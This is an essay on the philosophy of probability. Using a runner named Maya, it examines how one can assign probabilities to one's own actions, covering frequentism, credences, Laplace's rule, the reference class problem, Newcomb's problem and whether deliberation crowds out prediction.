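# Predicting Your Own Actions: Frequency, Credence and the Problem of Self-Reference

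## What a probability of your own action could mean

Maya says there is a 70% chance that she will go running tomorrow. People say similar things about finishing a chapter by Friday or not smoking for a month, and these remarks sound like forecasts of rain. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, ask what would make 70% the right number, while decision theorists, who study rational choice, ask how Maya may use it. Both answers depend on what the number measures, and philosophers of probability have given more than one account of that.

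The usual axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, don't settle what a probability of your own action means. They require that no probability is below 0, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probabilities of two events that exclude each other add up. So if running has probability 0.7, not running has 0.3, but the axioms don't explain the 0.7 itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, quantities that have nothing to do with probability also satisfy them. For example, if Maya cuts a loaf into pieces with 0.7 and 0.3 of its weight, those fractions satisfy every axiom.

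### A share of cases

On the frequency reading, Maya is reporting a relative frequency, which is the share of cases in a stated class (the reference class) in which an event occurs. If she ran on 70 of the last 100 days, 70% is a fact about those days that anyone with her diary can check.

The logician John Venn took this view in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He started from what he called a series, a long run of cases that are individually irregular but show a regular pattern overall. For example, the statement that two in three newborn children die before the age of sixty-three describes a proportion that varies in small groups and becomes steadier as the groups grow. A group of thirty need not include exactly twenty such deaths.

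The mathematician Richard von Mises made the idea stricter. His 1940 address to American statisticians, *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, allowed probabilities only inside a "kollektiv", an infinite sequence of observations that meets two conditions. The relative frequency of each result must approach a limit as the sequence goes on. That limit must also stay the same in any part of the sequence picked out by a rule that uses only each item's position and the results before it, which amounts to saying that no gambling system works. Von Mises granted that real sequences are finite, but he compared them to real straight lines, which are also finite even though geometry successfully treats lines as infinite.

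Maya's diary could easily fail the second condition. If she never runs four days in a row, the frequency of running drops from 70% overall to zero among days that follow three straight days of running. By von Mises's standard, her record is then not a kollektiv and 70% is not a probability, though it is still the correct share of days on which she ran.

Even if Maya's record passed, it would not give tomorrow's run a probability. Tomorrow happens once, so in a class containing only tomorrow, the relative frequency of running is 1 if she goes and 0 if she stays in bed. It cannot be 70%. If tomorrow is put in a larger class, the 70% describes that class. Von Mises insisted that an event has a probability only as a member of some sequence, and that the same event can belong to several sequences and have a different probability in each. (Tomorrow is a weekday, a winter morning and the day after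 a late night, and which of these Maya should count is a separate problem.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that the phrase "probability of death", when applied to a particular person, has "no meaning at all for us".

Venn reached much the same conclusion by a different argument, about how anyone could show that a belief was correct. Someone who believes that a certain mixture of gases will explode can light it and see. A 70% belief that Maya will run can't be shown correct this way, because she will either run or not, and neither outcome matches a 70% expectation. If she runs, the believer expected it too little, and if she doesn't, the believer expected it too much.

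Venn still had to explain why people feel that they half believe a tossed penny will land heads. He started from conduct. A man who wins £1 on every head and loses £1 on every tail will roughly break even. He will also roughly break even if he pays ten shillings, half a pound, before every toss and collects £1 on each head. The second arrangement puts a value of half a pound on each toss, and Venn thought that long practice with such arrangements had given people the notion of a half-belief about each one. He was willing to bet at such rates on a die that would be thrown only once, because the rule would break even over many throws, but he denied that he had one-sixth of a belief in the ace.

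The argument depends on testing a partial belief against a single event, as one would test a full belief, and a defender of partial belief can reject that test. The frequency reading also has awkward results. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, however fair it is. A class of seven days yields only sevenths, so from one week's diary Maya could report five in seven but never 70%. Some frequentists reply that the probability is the share there would be if the trials went on forever. For Maya, that would require endless mornings on which her age and address stayed the same, and it is far from clear that there is any fact about how often she would run on them.

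Venn had a further doubt that applies directly to a case like Maya's. He thought a good series needs main causes that stay fixed and many small ones that push equally often in either direction, as when a man throws quoits at a mark. What a single mind produces directly, he thought, tends to be either exactly regular or capricious. One builder makes all the houses in a row the same height, and a man who makes up numbers in his head cannot keep imitating dice. Venn knew that the numbers of suicides and misdirected letters are steady from year to year, but he attributed this to involuntary conditions such as health and employment, and added that a new law or a persuasive preacher disturbs the figures at once. Maya's diary reflects both involuntary causes and deliberate choices. Colds and bad nights vary much as Venn required, but one firm resolution in January can make the old record a poor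 guide to the new year.

### A degree of belief

The other main reading treats the probability as a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 held by a particular agent at a particular time. An act credence is an agent's credence that she herself will perform a given act. If Maya is reporting an act credence, her 70% is how strongly she believes tonight that she will run tomorrow, and it concerns only that run, not a series of runs. Her neighbour may have a credence of 0.4 that Maya will run, and Maya's own credence may be different by breakfast.

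In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy used betting to give "degree of belief" a precise meaning. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if Maya runs and nothing if she doesn't, and she would as readily buy it as sell it at £7. Her betting rate is the price divided by the prize, or 0.7, and de Finetti defined her probability as that rate. (Bets on one's own acts raise a special difficulty, since the prize is a reason to run.) Betting also shows why credences should obey the probability rules. If Maya has a credence of 0.7 in running and 0.4 in not running, she will pay £7 for a ticket on the run and £4 for a ticket against it. Exactly one ticket pays £10, so she loses £1 whether or not she runs. If her credences were 0.7 and 0.2, her neighbour could buy both tickets from her for £9 and collect £10. She avoids a sure loss only if her two credences add up to 1. Philosophers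 call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. There is a general theorem that anyone whose credences break the rules is open to a Dutch book, and a converse theorem that anyone whose credences keep the rules is not.

A credence of 0.01 in running and 0.99 in not running is just as safe from a Dutch book, even for someone who has run every day for ten years. De Finetti and his followers accepted this, and asked only that people follow the rules of probability and revise their credences properly when they learn something. Ramsey wanted to say more about which credences are reasonable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he imagined a man who always concludes that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome when he sees one, and asked how strongly it would be best for him to believe it. Ramsey answered that the man's credence should match the proportion of yellow toadstools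 that really are unwholesome. Maya may have a similar habit of setting her alarm and concluding that she will run. By Ramsey's standard, her best credence is the proportion of such evenings after which she has run.

So someone who takes the credence reading can still use the diary as evidence. Many philosophers would also say that if all Maya knows about tomorrow is that she runs on 70% of such days, her credence that she will run should be 0.7. But better evidence, such as an ankle she sprained this afternoon, would override that frequency.

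A third reading is objective chance. On this reading, 70% is the strength of a physical tendency in Maya and her surroundings to produce a run, whatever anyone believes. Charles Sanders Peirce, an early advocate of the idea, compared such a tendency in a die to a person's habit.

### Acting on the number and scoring it

Credences matter for choice because they are used to calculate an option's expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maya's neighbour would like to surprise her in the park tomorrow. Finding her there is worth 10 to him, waiting in the cold without finding her is worth −5, and staying in bed is worth 0. If he adopts her credence of 0.7, the expected utility of going is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, so he should go. With a credence of 0.3, it is −0.5, so he should stay in bed. Going is the better option whenever his credence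 is above one third, so he should make the same choice at 0.6 as at 0.7.

Ramsey came to think that credence amounts to this role in choice. His 1929 *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript to his earlier essay, replaced his psychological account of subjective probability with a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. This partly answers Venn's complaint that nobody can find one-sixth of a belief in the ace. Maya can have a credence of 0.7 that she will run without finding 70% of a conviction by introspection, as long as 0.7 is the number that makes sense of what she would choose when something depends on whether she runs.

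Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the things given a probability of 70% happen. Suppose Maya forecasts every night whether she will run the next morning, and on a hundred of those nights she puts the probability at 70%. She is well calibrated at that level if she runs on 69 of the mornings that follow, and overconfident if she runs on only 45. A single morning can't show which she is, so even people who reject Venn's series as an account of what credences are still need a series to test them. The series can include different kinds of events. Venn noticed that a man who buys an annuity, insures a railway journey and enters a lottery is building up a series of unlike events, and Maya could likewise pool her forecasts about running with those about answering letters.

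### How the case differs from rain

Everything so far would apply, with small changes, to a forecast of rain. Maya's case has three features that a weather forecast lacks.

Maya can make it true that she runs by getting up and doing it, whereas a meteorologist who has announced a 70% chance of rain can only wait. Her control is incomplete, since the alarm may fail or she may wake with a fever. If such accidents accounted for all of the missing 30%, hers would be an ordinary forecast about alarms and fevers. Any part of the 30% that represents her deciding not to go is puzzling, because it makes her uncertain about something she herself will settle.

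Unlike a rain forecast, her forecast can also change the event it predicts. After saying 70%, she may feel that the run is as good as done and sleep through the alarm, or she may be so annoyed by the remaining 30% that she sets a second one. Ramsey noticed that making a bet can change the opinion it was meant to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who bets a lot on sleeping well tonight and lies awake because of it.

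If Maya knows that her forecasts affect what she does, she has to allow for the effect of the one she is making. Suppose that whenever she believes she has a 70% chance of running, she grows complacent and runs only half the time. Then by her own reckoning 70% is too high. But she can't just switch to 50%, because believing that might alarm her into running nine days in ten. She needs a fixed point, a credence that is still right once she holds it. Her neighbour has told nobody his forecast, so he can predict whether she will run without allowing for the forecast's effect on her.

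If Maya has to give a number and defend it, she starts with an estimate from her record. She has to be able to believe that estimate while the decision is still open, which some philosophers think she cannot do. To find out how strong the belief is, she needs a measure, such as a bet, that does not itself make her more likely to run. She then corrects the number for any effect the belief has on whether she runs. After that she can use it in a choice, such as whether to pay for a year at the running club, and later check it against the diary.

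## Estimating from your past record

Suppose Maya's diary covers twenty mornings, and she ran on fourteen of them. On the frequency reading, she only has to divide 14 by 20 to get the relative frequency of running, 0.70. On the credence reading, the diary is evidence, and she needs a way to turn it into a degree of belief that she will run tomorrow.

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known rule for estimating a probability from a past record. Under his rule, the estimated probability that Maya runs is her number of runs plus one, divided by the number of mornings plus two. She ran on 14 of 20 mornings, so the estimate is 15/22, or about 0.68.

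The extra one and two follow from Maya's starting assumption. She supposes that mornings like these produce runs at some rate q, and before opening the diary she treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally credible. The average of those values is 1/2, so her credence in a run on the first morning is 1/2. Each run she reads about makes high values of q more credible, because a run was more likely if q was high, and each morning in bed does the same for low values. After s runs and f mornings in bed, the weight on each value is proportional to q^s × (1 − q)^f, and the average of q under those weights is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

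The frequency and the credence nearly agree after twenty mornings, but they differ more when the record is very short. After a single run, the frequency is 1, but Laplace's rule gives 2/3. With no mornings recorded, the frequency is 0/0, which is undefined, and Laplace's rule gives 1/2. That 1/2 comes entirely from the starting assumption, and Maya could reasonably have chosen a different one. If she had begun as though she had already seen four runs and four mornings in bed, the same diary would give her a credence of 19/30, or about 0.63. The starting assumption matters less as the diary gets longer. With 140 runs in 200 mornings, the two assumptions give 0.698 and 0.690.

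### Which mornings to count

The forecast for tomorrow is frost. Maya ran on two of the six cold mornings in her diary and twelve of the other fourteen. If she counts only the cold mornings, the frequency drops to 0.33 and Laplace's rule gives 3/8, or 0.375. She can therefore use the same diary to reach a credence of 0.68 in tomorrow's run, based on all twenty mornings, or 0.375, based on the cold ones. Only the first makes her more likely to run than not.

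Deciding which class to use is what philosophers call the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the problem affects the credence reading, even though a credence is about tomorrow and not about a class, and that versions of it affect every other leading interpretation of probability. Maya faced the problem before she could use Laplace's rule, because she had to decide whether to give it twenty mornings or six. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling the number a credence leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain it.

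If Maya used everything she knows about tomorrow, she would have no earlier mornings to count. Tomorrow is also a Tuesday, the day after a late dinner and her first morning with new shoes, and no earlier morning had all of those features. If she matches on fewer features, she has more mornings to count, but many of them were not much like tomorrow. She has to judge which features matter, and the diary can help a little. If cold made no difference to her, six mornings picked at random from the twenty would include two runs or fewer only about 4% of the time. That is fair evidence that cold matters, provided she didn't try a dozen other features first and keep the most striking one.

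*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across a whole set of predictions, even though they can't solve it for one individual. That could help an insurer, who makes many predictions at once, but Maya wants a probability for a single morning.

The problem is worse for one's own acts. Maya, unlike a meteorologist, can change the features of the day she is predicting. If she firmly resolves tonight to run, tomorrow belongs to the class of mornings after a firm resolution. If she has never made such a resolution before, that class has no past members, and Laplace's rule gives an uninformative 1/2.

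She also can't rely on a class's frequency if she joins the class only because she likes that frequency. Suppose she ran on nine of the ten mornings after she left her shoes by the door, and she left them there on evenings when she already felt keen to run. If she puts them there tonight only to get into the 90% class, she will lack the keenness that probably explained most of those runs.

### When the order of cases does not matter

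De Finetti thought probabilities were only credences, so he had to explain why sensible people's credences end up close to frequencies. His explanation starts from a judgement called exchangeability. A series of mornings is exchangeable for Maya if her credence in any pattern of runs depends only on how many runs it contains, not on their order. Over three mornings, for instance, she gives the same credence to skipping only the first, only the second or only the third.

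De Finetti proved that if Maya would judge this way about a series of any length, her credences must behave as if she ran at a fixed, unknown rate q, spread her credence over the possible values of q, and treated the mornings as independent given q. She doesn't have to believe that such a rate exists. With Laplace's even spread, her credence for two mornings is 1/3 that she runs on both, 1/3 that she runs on neither, and 1/6 for each of the two mixed orders. Her credence in a run on the first morning is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Once she has run, her credence in a second run is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, as Laplace's rule gives. As the diary grows, her credence approaches the observed frequency, unless she ruled that frequency out at the start.

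On this account, choosing a reference class means judging which mornings are exchangeable. If Maya pools all twenty, she treats cold and mild mornings as exchangeable, which is hard to defend once she has seen 2 in 6 on cold mornings and 12 in 14 on mild ones. She can still treat the cold mornings as exchangeable with one another.

A new decision breaks exchangeability. Suppose Maya makes her resolution on the evening of day 20. If the resolution helps at all, she should think it more likely that she stays in bed on day 20 and runs on day 21 than the reverse. The order then matters, so she can no longer justify 15/22. A trend has the same effect. If her six mornings in bed were the last six, Laplace's rule would still give 15/22, but she should expect a lower chance of running.

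Knowing your record can also change what you do next. Counting wet days doesn't affect the weather, but counting her runs can affect whether Maya runs again. Suppose she has promised her sister fifteen runs in twenty-one mornings. If she adds up her diary after twenty mornings and finds fourteen, she becomes much more likely to run tomorrow because she knows she needs one more. Without the promise, the same total might please her so much that she takes the day off. Either way, the diary records what she did before she knew the total, so it may be a poor guide to what she will do now that she knows it.

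### Resolving against the odds

A person who makes a new resolution may still have statistics to go on, because other people may have made the same one. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, describes someone who decides to quit smoking, throws away her cigarettes and tells her friends that she won't smoke any more. She has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they quit for good. She has no record of her own, no special incentive and ordinary willpower. The figures describe people who resolved to quit, so they still apply to her after she makes her resolution. Should she believe that she will succeed?

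If she believes she will do what she has decided to do, she believes against her evidence, but Marušić argues that without this belief her decision isn't serious, because a decision is supposed to settle what she will do. He thinks the same about promises. Someone who knows the divorce rates when she marries makes a sincere promise only if she believes she will stay married.

Marušić rejects the idea that the smoker can avoid the problem by having a low credence in success and getting on with quitting. Someone with a credence of 0.66 that a friend's train will be on time can't sincerely assert that it will be, and he thinks a sincere promise needs at least as much belief as a sincere assertion. Maya's 0.68 may be a fair summary of the diary, but by that standard it is too low for her to sincerely promise a running partner that she'll be in the park at seven.

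Marušić's own solution depends on the difference between predicting and deciding. The smoker's doctor can only predict whether she will quit, so the doctor's belief should follow the evidence. The smoker can also ask whether quitting is worth doing, and Marušić holds that the practical reasons that make it rational for her to decide to quit also make it rational for her to believe that she will. This applies only to what is up to her, meaning that in every relevant possibility where she fails, she fails because she stopped trying. Quitting smoking meets this condition, but getting into Yale Law School doesn't, because she could try as hard as possible and still lose to better candidates. She also can't ignore the statistics, because they still bear on whether to quit and how to go about it.

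Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, develop the view with the example of a marathon runner who has an 80% chance of winning a starting place in a lottery and, if she wins one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on each. But she can decide to run if she gets a place, whereas she can't sensibly decide to run if she runs. They attribute the difference to what would count as a reason to drop out. Her plan can depend on having a sound ankle, because a sprain on the day would be a reason to drop out, but it can't depend on whether she still feels like going, because simply wanting to stay in bed would not be.

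Evidentialists, who hold that evidence alone determines what a person should believe, can reply that the smoker should not make the decision in the first place. Marušić objects that this would rule out far too much, including resolutions to learn Chinese or to read all of Proust next summer. It also doesn't help someone who has already promised and must now decide what to do, even if the promise was a mistake.

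A simpler objection is that probable failure can be a bad reason not to try. Suppose one in nine serious attempts to quit smoking succeeds, and nobody quits without trying seriously. A smoker who doesn't resolve to quit because she would probably fail reduces her chance from one in nine to zero. Smoking is harmful enough that a one-in-nine chance of quitting is worth some bad weeks.

Evidentialists do better if they tell her to resolve to quit anyway, while believing that she will probably fail. Marušić thinks this combination is irrational. It commits her to something like "I will quit, and I probably won't", and he doubts that someone who expects to go on smoking has a good reason to move her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. But the reservation is a weak example, because moving it takes almost no effort and removes a temptation, so it makes sense even if her chance of success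 is one in nine. He says, rightly, that a person who expects to fail should hedge, but she can hedge and try at the same time. She can buy nicotine patches and warn her family that quitting may take several attempts, and most people would call her serious about it.

Marušić's view causes problems when someone needs a probability. If ninety smokers in this position all believe outright that they will quit, about eighty of them are wrong, and each could have predicted that most of the others would fail. He answers that a belief about one's own free action aims at being made true, so the standards for the doctor's belief don't apply to it. But the smoker will use it in bets and plans like any other belief. If it leads her to pay £9 for a ticket worth £10 if she quits, then at one chance in nine she loses nearly £8 on average (ignoring any effect of the bet on her resolve). She can't avoid this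 by keeping a separate credence of 1/9 for betting, because, as Marušić himself warns, people who believe they will do something and also believe they probably won't are open to a Dutch book.

In the later paper, Marušić and Schwenkler concede that a 20% chance of giving up can prevent the runner from knowing that she will run, just as someone who often makes mistakes in long calculations may not know that her answer is right even when it is. If evidence of past failures can take away the runner's knowledge, it is hard to see why it should not also affect how strongly she believes that she will run.

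So for someone who has to state a probability, the evidentialist answer seems better. Maya can resolve to run in the frost and still put her chances at 0.375, or somewhat higher if she has reason to think her resolutions work. Some philosophers deny that she can hold such a credence while she is still deciding. But the opposing view is right that the chance she simply gives up, which is part of the remaining 0.625, is not in itself a reason to give up.

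### Newcomb's problem and the observer's probability

The smoker and her doctor had the same evidence, but sometimes an agent knows things about herself that an observer doesn't. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, shows why that matters. A participant faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already examined her and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

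According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected result, given that she performs it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $101,000, so she should take one. According to causal decision theory, she should consider only what her act causes. Her choice doesn't affect whether the million is in the box, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so she should take both.

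The statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a moderately good predictor could exist today, whereas many philosophers treat the predictor as science fiction. Neal's predictor would sort people into reference classes, for example by education and blood pressure, and look up how often people in each class had taken one box.

Neal then distinguishes two probabilities that the predictor is right. An outside observer bases hers on objective information such as past frequencies, while the participant must consider everything she knows, including how her deliberation is going. Neal counts a problem as a genuine Newcomb problem only if the two probabilities are equal or nearly so, whichever choice the participant makes.

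Frequency and credence differ in a game-show story that Neal takes from Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the predictor asked her only whether she was one. Her classmates scoff at anyone who takes one box, so she can work out that the predictor expected her to take both and left the opaque box empty. An observer who knows only the predictor's success rate would give a contestant who takes one box a 99% chance of the million. The student's own credence that the money is there is close to zero whatever she does. Evidential decision theory has to use her credence, so it recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does.

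A small gap between the two probabilities need not change the advice. Neal works out a case in which the predictor is right 70% of the time and uses two categories, containing 60% and 40% of the population. A participant who knows her category, but not how its members tend to choose, should estimate the predictor's accuracy at 0.727 if she is in the larger category and 0.660 if she is in the smaller. At 0.660, the expected value of taking one box is $660,000 and of taking both is $341,000, so evidential decision theory still favours taking one.

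Prior opinions about her own category can make a bigger difference. In one of his examples, a participant whose category makes up a fifth of the population should give the predictor a 0.769 chance of being right if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both. The expected value is then $769,000 for one box and $714,000 for both. With the observer's figure of 0.70, it would be $700,000 for one box and $301,000 for both. The evidential argument depends on how much her choice changes her credence that the million is there, and her private opinions remove most of that change.

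Her choice is evidence about the prediction only if she thinks she resembles the people the predictor studied. Neal illustrates this with a version in which the predictor treats everyone alike, and fills the opaque box if most people would take it alone. Suppose a participant knows that either 70% or 30% of people would take it alone, and finds these equally credible. If she sees herself as typical, her credence that she will take one box is 0.7 given that the share is 70%, and 0.3 given that it is 30%. When she does take one box, her credence that the share is 70% becomes (0.5 × 0.7)/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7. She infers a frequency from her own act, the reverse of Maya's inference, but both have to treat the new case as exchangeable with the others. A participant who has just thought of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes may have reason to doubt that she is typical.

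Neal thinks that a participant facing this kind of predictor should take both boxes even when the two probabilities agree. He compares her to someone who knows that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Nearly everyone agrees that this person may smoke if she enjoys it, although smoking is evidence that she has the lesion. Defenders of evidential decision theory usually reply that her craving is already evidence of the lesion, and that smoking adds no more. Neal therefore imagines a lesion that affects which decision theory people follow. Everyone in this version wants to smoke, so a craving is not evidence of the lesion. He still thinks she should smoke, but he admits that this is an intuitive judgement and that an evidential theorist might disagree.

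The two probabilities can also differ in everyday cases. Suppose Maya's neighbour predicts every night that she will run the next morning. He has been right on fourteen mornings out of twenty, so someone who knew only his score would give tonight's prediction a 70% chance of being right. Maya knows that he always predicts a run, so he will be right if and only if she runs. His score is just the share of mornings she ran, which she could have got from her own diary.

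## Whether you can predict an act while deciding on it

On a frosty morning, Maya is lying in bed deciding whether to run. Last night she put her chances at 0.375, based on the cold mornings in her diary. Her sister now messages to ask how likely she is to come. Can Maya give the same answer while she is still deciding?

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought you can't predict an act while deciding on it, because "deliberation crowds out prediction". In the weak form of this crowding-out thesis, Maya can't be certain whether she will run while she is deciding. In the strong form, she can't have any credence about it, whether 0.375 or 0.99. Both forms allow her to have credences about other people's acts, and about her own acts when she isn't deciding on them. So she could have had a credence of 0.375 last night, as long as she hadn't started to make up her mind.

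The weak form is commonly stated as a rule about probabilities. Wlodek Rabinowicz, a critic of the strong form, wrote that an agent does not give probability 0 or 1 to any option she is choosing between, a statement Herrmann quotes in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023). Levi corrected this statement. His own version, which Hájek sets out in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), doesn't mention probabilities. It requires the agent to regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that her taking it is consistent with everything she fully believes. Levi could therefore hold both the weak and strong forms. On Levi's view, Maya should regard running and staying in bed as open without assigning a probability to either.

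### Ramsey and Spohn

The idea goes back to Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". He meant that a choice I am making now is not evidence about the past for me, although it can be for other people. If Maya's neighbour sees her running in the park, he can infer that she slept well, but Maya can't sensibly decide to run as a way of finding out how she slept.

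Ramsey also explained how a person can deliberate without act credences. He thought she asks what will happen if she does one thing or another (Liu and Price 2019, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*). Maya may be fairly confident that she will be late for work if she runs. Ramsey held that she can believe this to some degree without having any degree of belief that she will run, because whether she runs is up to her and not an "intellectual problem" for her. He allowed that she could wonder whether she will keep up a habit next month, but only by treating her future self as if it were somebody else.

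Wolfgang Spohn turned this into a claim about decision models in 1977. He thought almost anyone would find it absurd to give a person subjective probabilities "for things which are under his control". His main argument was that such probabilities have no work to do. Maya's choice depends on what she expects from each option and how much she would like it, and how likely she is to choose it doesn't come into it. Nobody could work out her act credences from her choices and preferences, so a model of those choices and preferences should leave them out. (Spohn and Levi also argued from the odd results of betting on one's own acts.)

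This argument doesn't establish the strong form. Maya could have act credences that play no part in her choice, just as she can prefer mild weather to frost without that preference helping her choose between running and staying in bed. Hájek takes this comparison from Edward Elliott, and it seems to refute the inference that act credences are absent because they are useless for choosing. Credences also have a more basic function than guiding choice, which is to represent what a person is uncertain about.

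### Act probabilities in Savage and Jeffrey

Whether act probabilities are useless for choosing depends partly on the decision theory. In Leonard Savage's theory, which is still standard in economics, states and acts are separate kinds of thing. A state is a way the world might be, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. Suppose running through the park is worth −2 to Maya if the path is icy and 8 if it is clear, and staying in bed is worth 1 either way. If her credence in ice is 0.3, the expected utility of running is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 8 = 5, so she should run. Savage gives probabilities only to states, so "Maya will run", which describes an act, has no probability.

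Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* treats acts, states and outcomes as propositions, and Maya can have credences in all of them. To value running, she averages its value with ice and its value without, weighting each by her credence in that condition given that she runs. On the usual definition, her credence in ice given that she runs is her credence in "I run and it is icy" divided by her credence in "I run". She therefore needs a credence above zero that she will run.

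But the size of her credence in running makes no difference to the choice. Her credence might be 0.7, made up of 0.21 for running on ice and 0.49 for running on a clear path. Dividing each part by 0.7 gives weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so running is worth 5, as before. If her credence were only 0.1, made up of 0.03 and 0.07, dividing by 0.1 would give the same weights and the same value. Herrmann, who prefers Jeffrey's theory, calls this a "fairly underwhelming" role for act probabilities. A defender of the strong form can remove even that role by treating the credence in ice given running as basic instead of defining it by division. Ramsey did so, and so does Hájek, for other reasons.

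The size of Maya's credence in running does matter if she wants to know how good a morning to expect. With a credence of 0.7, the expected value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, and with a credence of 0.1 it is 1.4. But this forecast doesn't help her choose. Neither theory settles the dispute, since Savage left act probabilities out when he set up his framework and Jeffrey included them in his.

### Arguments from agency

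Other defences of the strong form start from what it is to be an agent. Huw Price, following Ramsey, argued that an agent has, from her own point of view, no evidence about how she will choose. If credences should reflect evidence, she should have no credence about her choice.

Hájek replies that people usually have plenty of evidence. Maya has her diary, and she may also notice a slight inclination to stay in bed that nobody else could detect. Her evidence about the run is better than her neighbour's, so it would be strange if he could have a credence and she couldn't. A lack of evidence doesn't always rule out a credence either. Someone in a maze who has to turn left or right, and has only begun to think about it, could reasonably give each option a probability of a half.

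Price later argued that a deliberating agent has a special authority about her own acts, which overrides any mere prediction. Hájek answers that if the agent has this authority and onlookers lack it, then the onlookers should be the ones to do without credences. This is a good reply if Maya has authority because she knows more than the onlookers, but a weaker one if she has it because she settles what she will do. A tennis umpire has the second kind of authority over a line call, and it doesn't depend on how well the umpire can predict their own calls.

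Jennie Louise described, without fully endorsing, a further argument that deciding and predicting need incompatible standpoints. Maya assumes that she can act for reasons when she deliberates, but supposedly treats herself as an object moved by causes outside her control when she predicts. Hájek rejects this claim about prediction. A friend can predict what Maya will do by imagining herself in Maya's place and asking which reasons would move her, and this treats Maya as an agent. Maya can predict herself in the same way.

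Some philosophers compare the standpoints of deciding and predicting to the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, but never both at once. The comparison suits experiences better than credences. Maya, for example, still has a high credence that her kettle works while she is thinking about something else. Hájek adds that groups also deliberate, even though a committee choosing between two candidates has no experience that could switch from one view to the other.

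By 2015 Price had moved to a milder position. A deliberating agent may have credences about her own acts, but they are disconnected from her decision, as a clutch disconnects an engine from the wheels. Hájek points out that this gives up the strong form of the view, because it allows her to have those credences.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova offers what she considers a better version of the appeal to agency. She starts from Marušić's contrast between giving up on a marathon and failing to win a place in its entry lottery. If a runner thinks about her chance of giving up as she would about the lottery, she treats something that is up to her as though it weren't, and she may cause her own failure. Vavova's more serious case is a woman deciding whether to go on in philosophy, where by one estimate women hold 16.6% of full-time posts. The woman can use the figure to plan, for example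 by finding people who will support her through difficult periods, but it would be a mistake to treat it like the odds in a lottery.

That argument is about how to use an act credence, and Vavova accepts that you can rationally have one while deliberating. Her view fits the earlier conclusion about Maya's resolution, that the chance of simply giving up is not in itself a reason to give up.

### Credences that vanish and return

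The simplest of Hájek's own objections is that a person deliberating about an act is uncertain whether she will do it, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty we have. People also seem to make comparisons while deliberating. A diner who is still choosing can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and much more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. If one of two universities raises its offer by $10,000, it is natural for a student who hasn't decided between them to think she is now more likely to go there.

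A second group of objections concerns how credences change. Bayesians, who model rational belief with probabilities, normally require people to revise their credences only in response to evidence. When Maya learns something, her new credence in running should equal her earlier credence in running conditional on what she learned. On the strong form, however, she has a credence of 0.375 at midnight, none at half past six, and one near 1 once she has decided. She loses the first credence because she has started deliberating, not because she has received evidence about the run.

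The strong form also conflicts with the Reflection Principle, proposed by Bas van Fraassen in 1984, under which your credence now should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Suppose Maya will hear a weather forecast at ten o'clock, and thinks it equally likely that her credence in running will then be 0.5 or 0.25. Her credence now should be 0.375. If it were 0.45, she would be expecting her future credence to be too low on average, which makes sense only if she thinks she will handle the forecast badly. Herrmann, following Simon Huttegger, uses the principle to test whether a person expects to learn rationally. On the strong form, Maya knows at midnight that at half past six she will have no credence in running. She then has no later credence to average, yet her 0.375 looks reasonable.

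In another of Hájek's cases, the agent doesn't know that she is the one choosing. Suppose Maya reads an anonymous file about somebody who is deciding whether to run, and forms a credence of 0.4 that this person will go. Then she realises that the file is about her. The strong form requires her to give up that credence, although all she has done is learn something more. Now suppose there are two files, and she knows that one of them is hers but isn't certain which. Even if she is 99.9% sure, she can be certain of obeying the rule only if she has no credence about either person's choice.

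Someone who has no credences about her own acts must also lack credences about some of their effects. If Maya is certain that her sister will be pleased if and only if Maya runs, any credence she has that her sister will be pleased is also a credence that she will run. Similarly, suppose a participant in Newcomb's problem thinks the predictor is 90% likely to be right whichever choice she makes, and has a credence of 0.66 that the million is in the opaque box. Her credence that she will take only that box must then be 0.7, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If she had no credence about her choice, she could have none about whether the million is in the box, even though the predictor filled it or left it empty yesterday. Causal decision theory uses her credence about the box to calculate the value of each option, so in such cases it seems to require credences about acts as well.

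Hájek admits that a defender can accept all these gaps. But the strong form would then cover much more than the agent's own options, including many matters on which she could have excellent evidence.

### Deliberation as an update in progress

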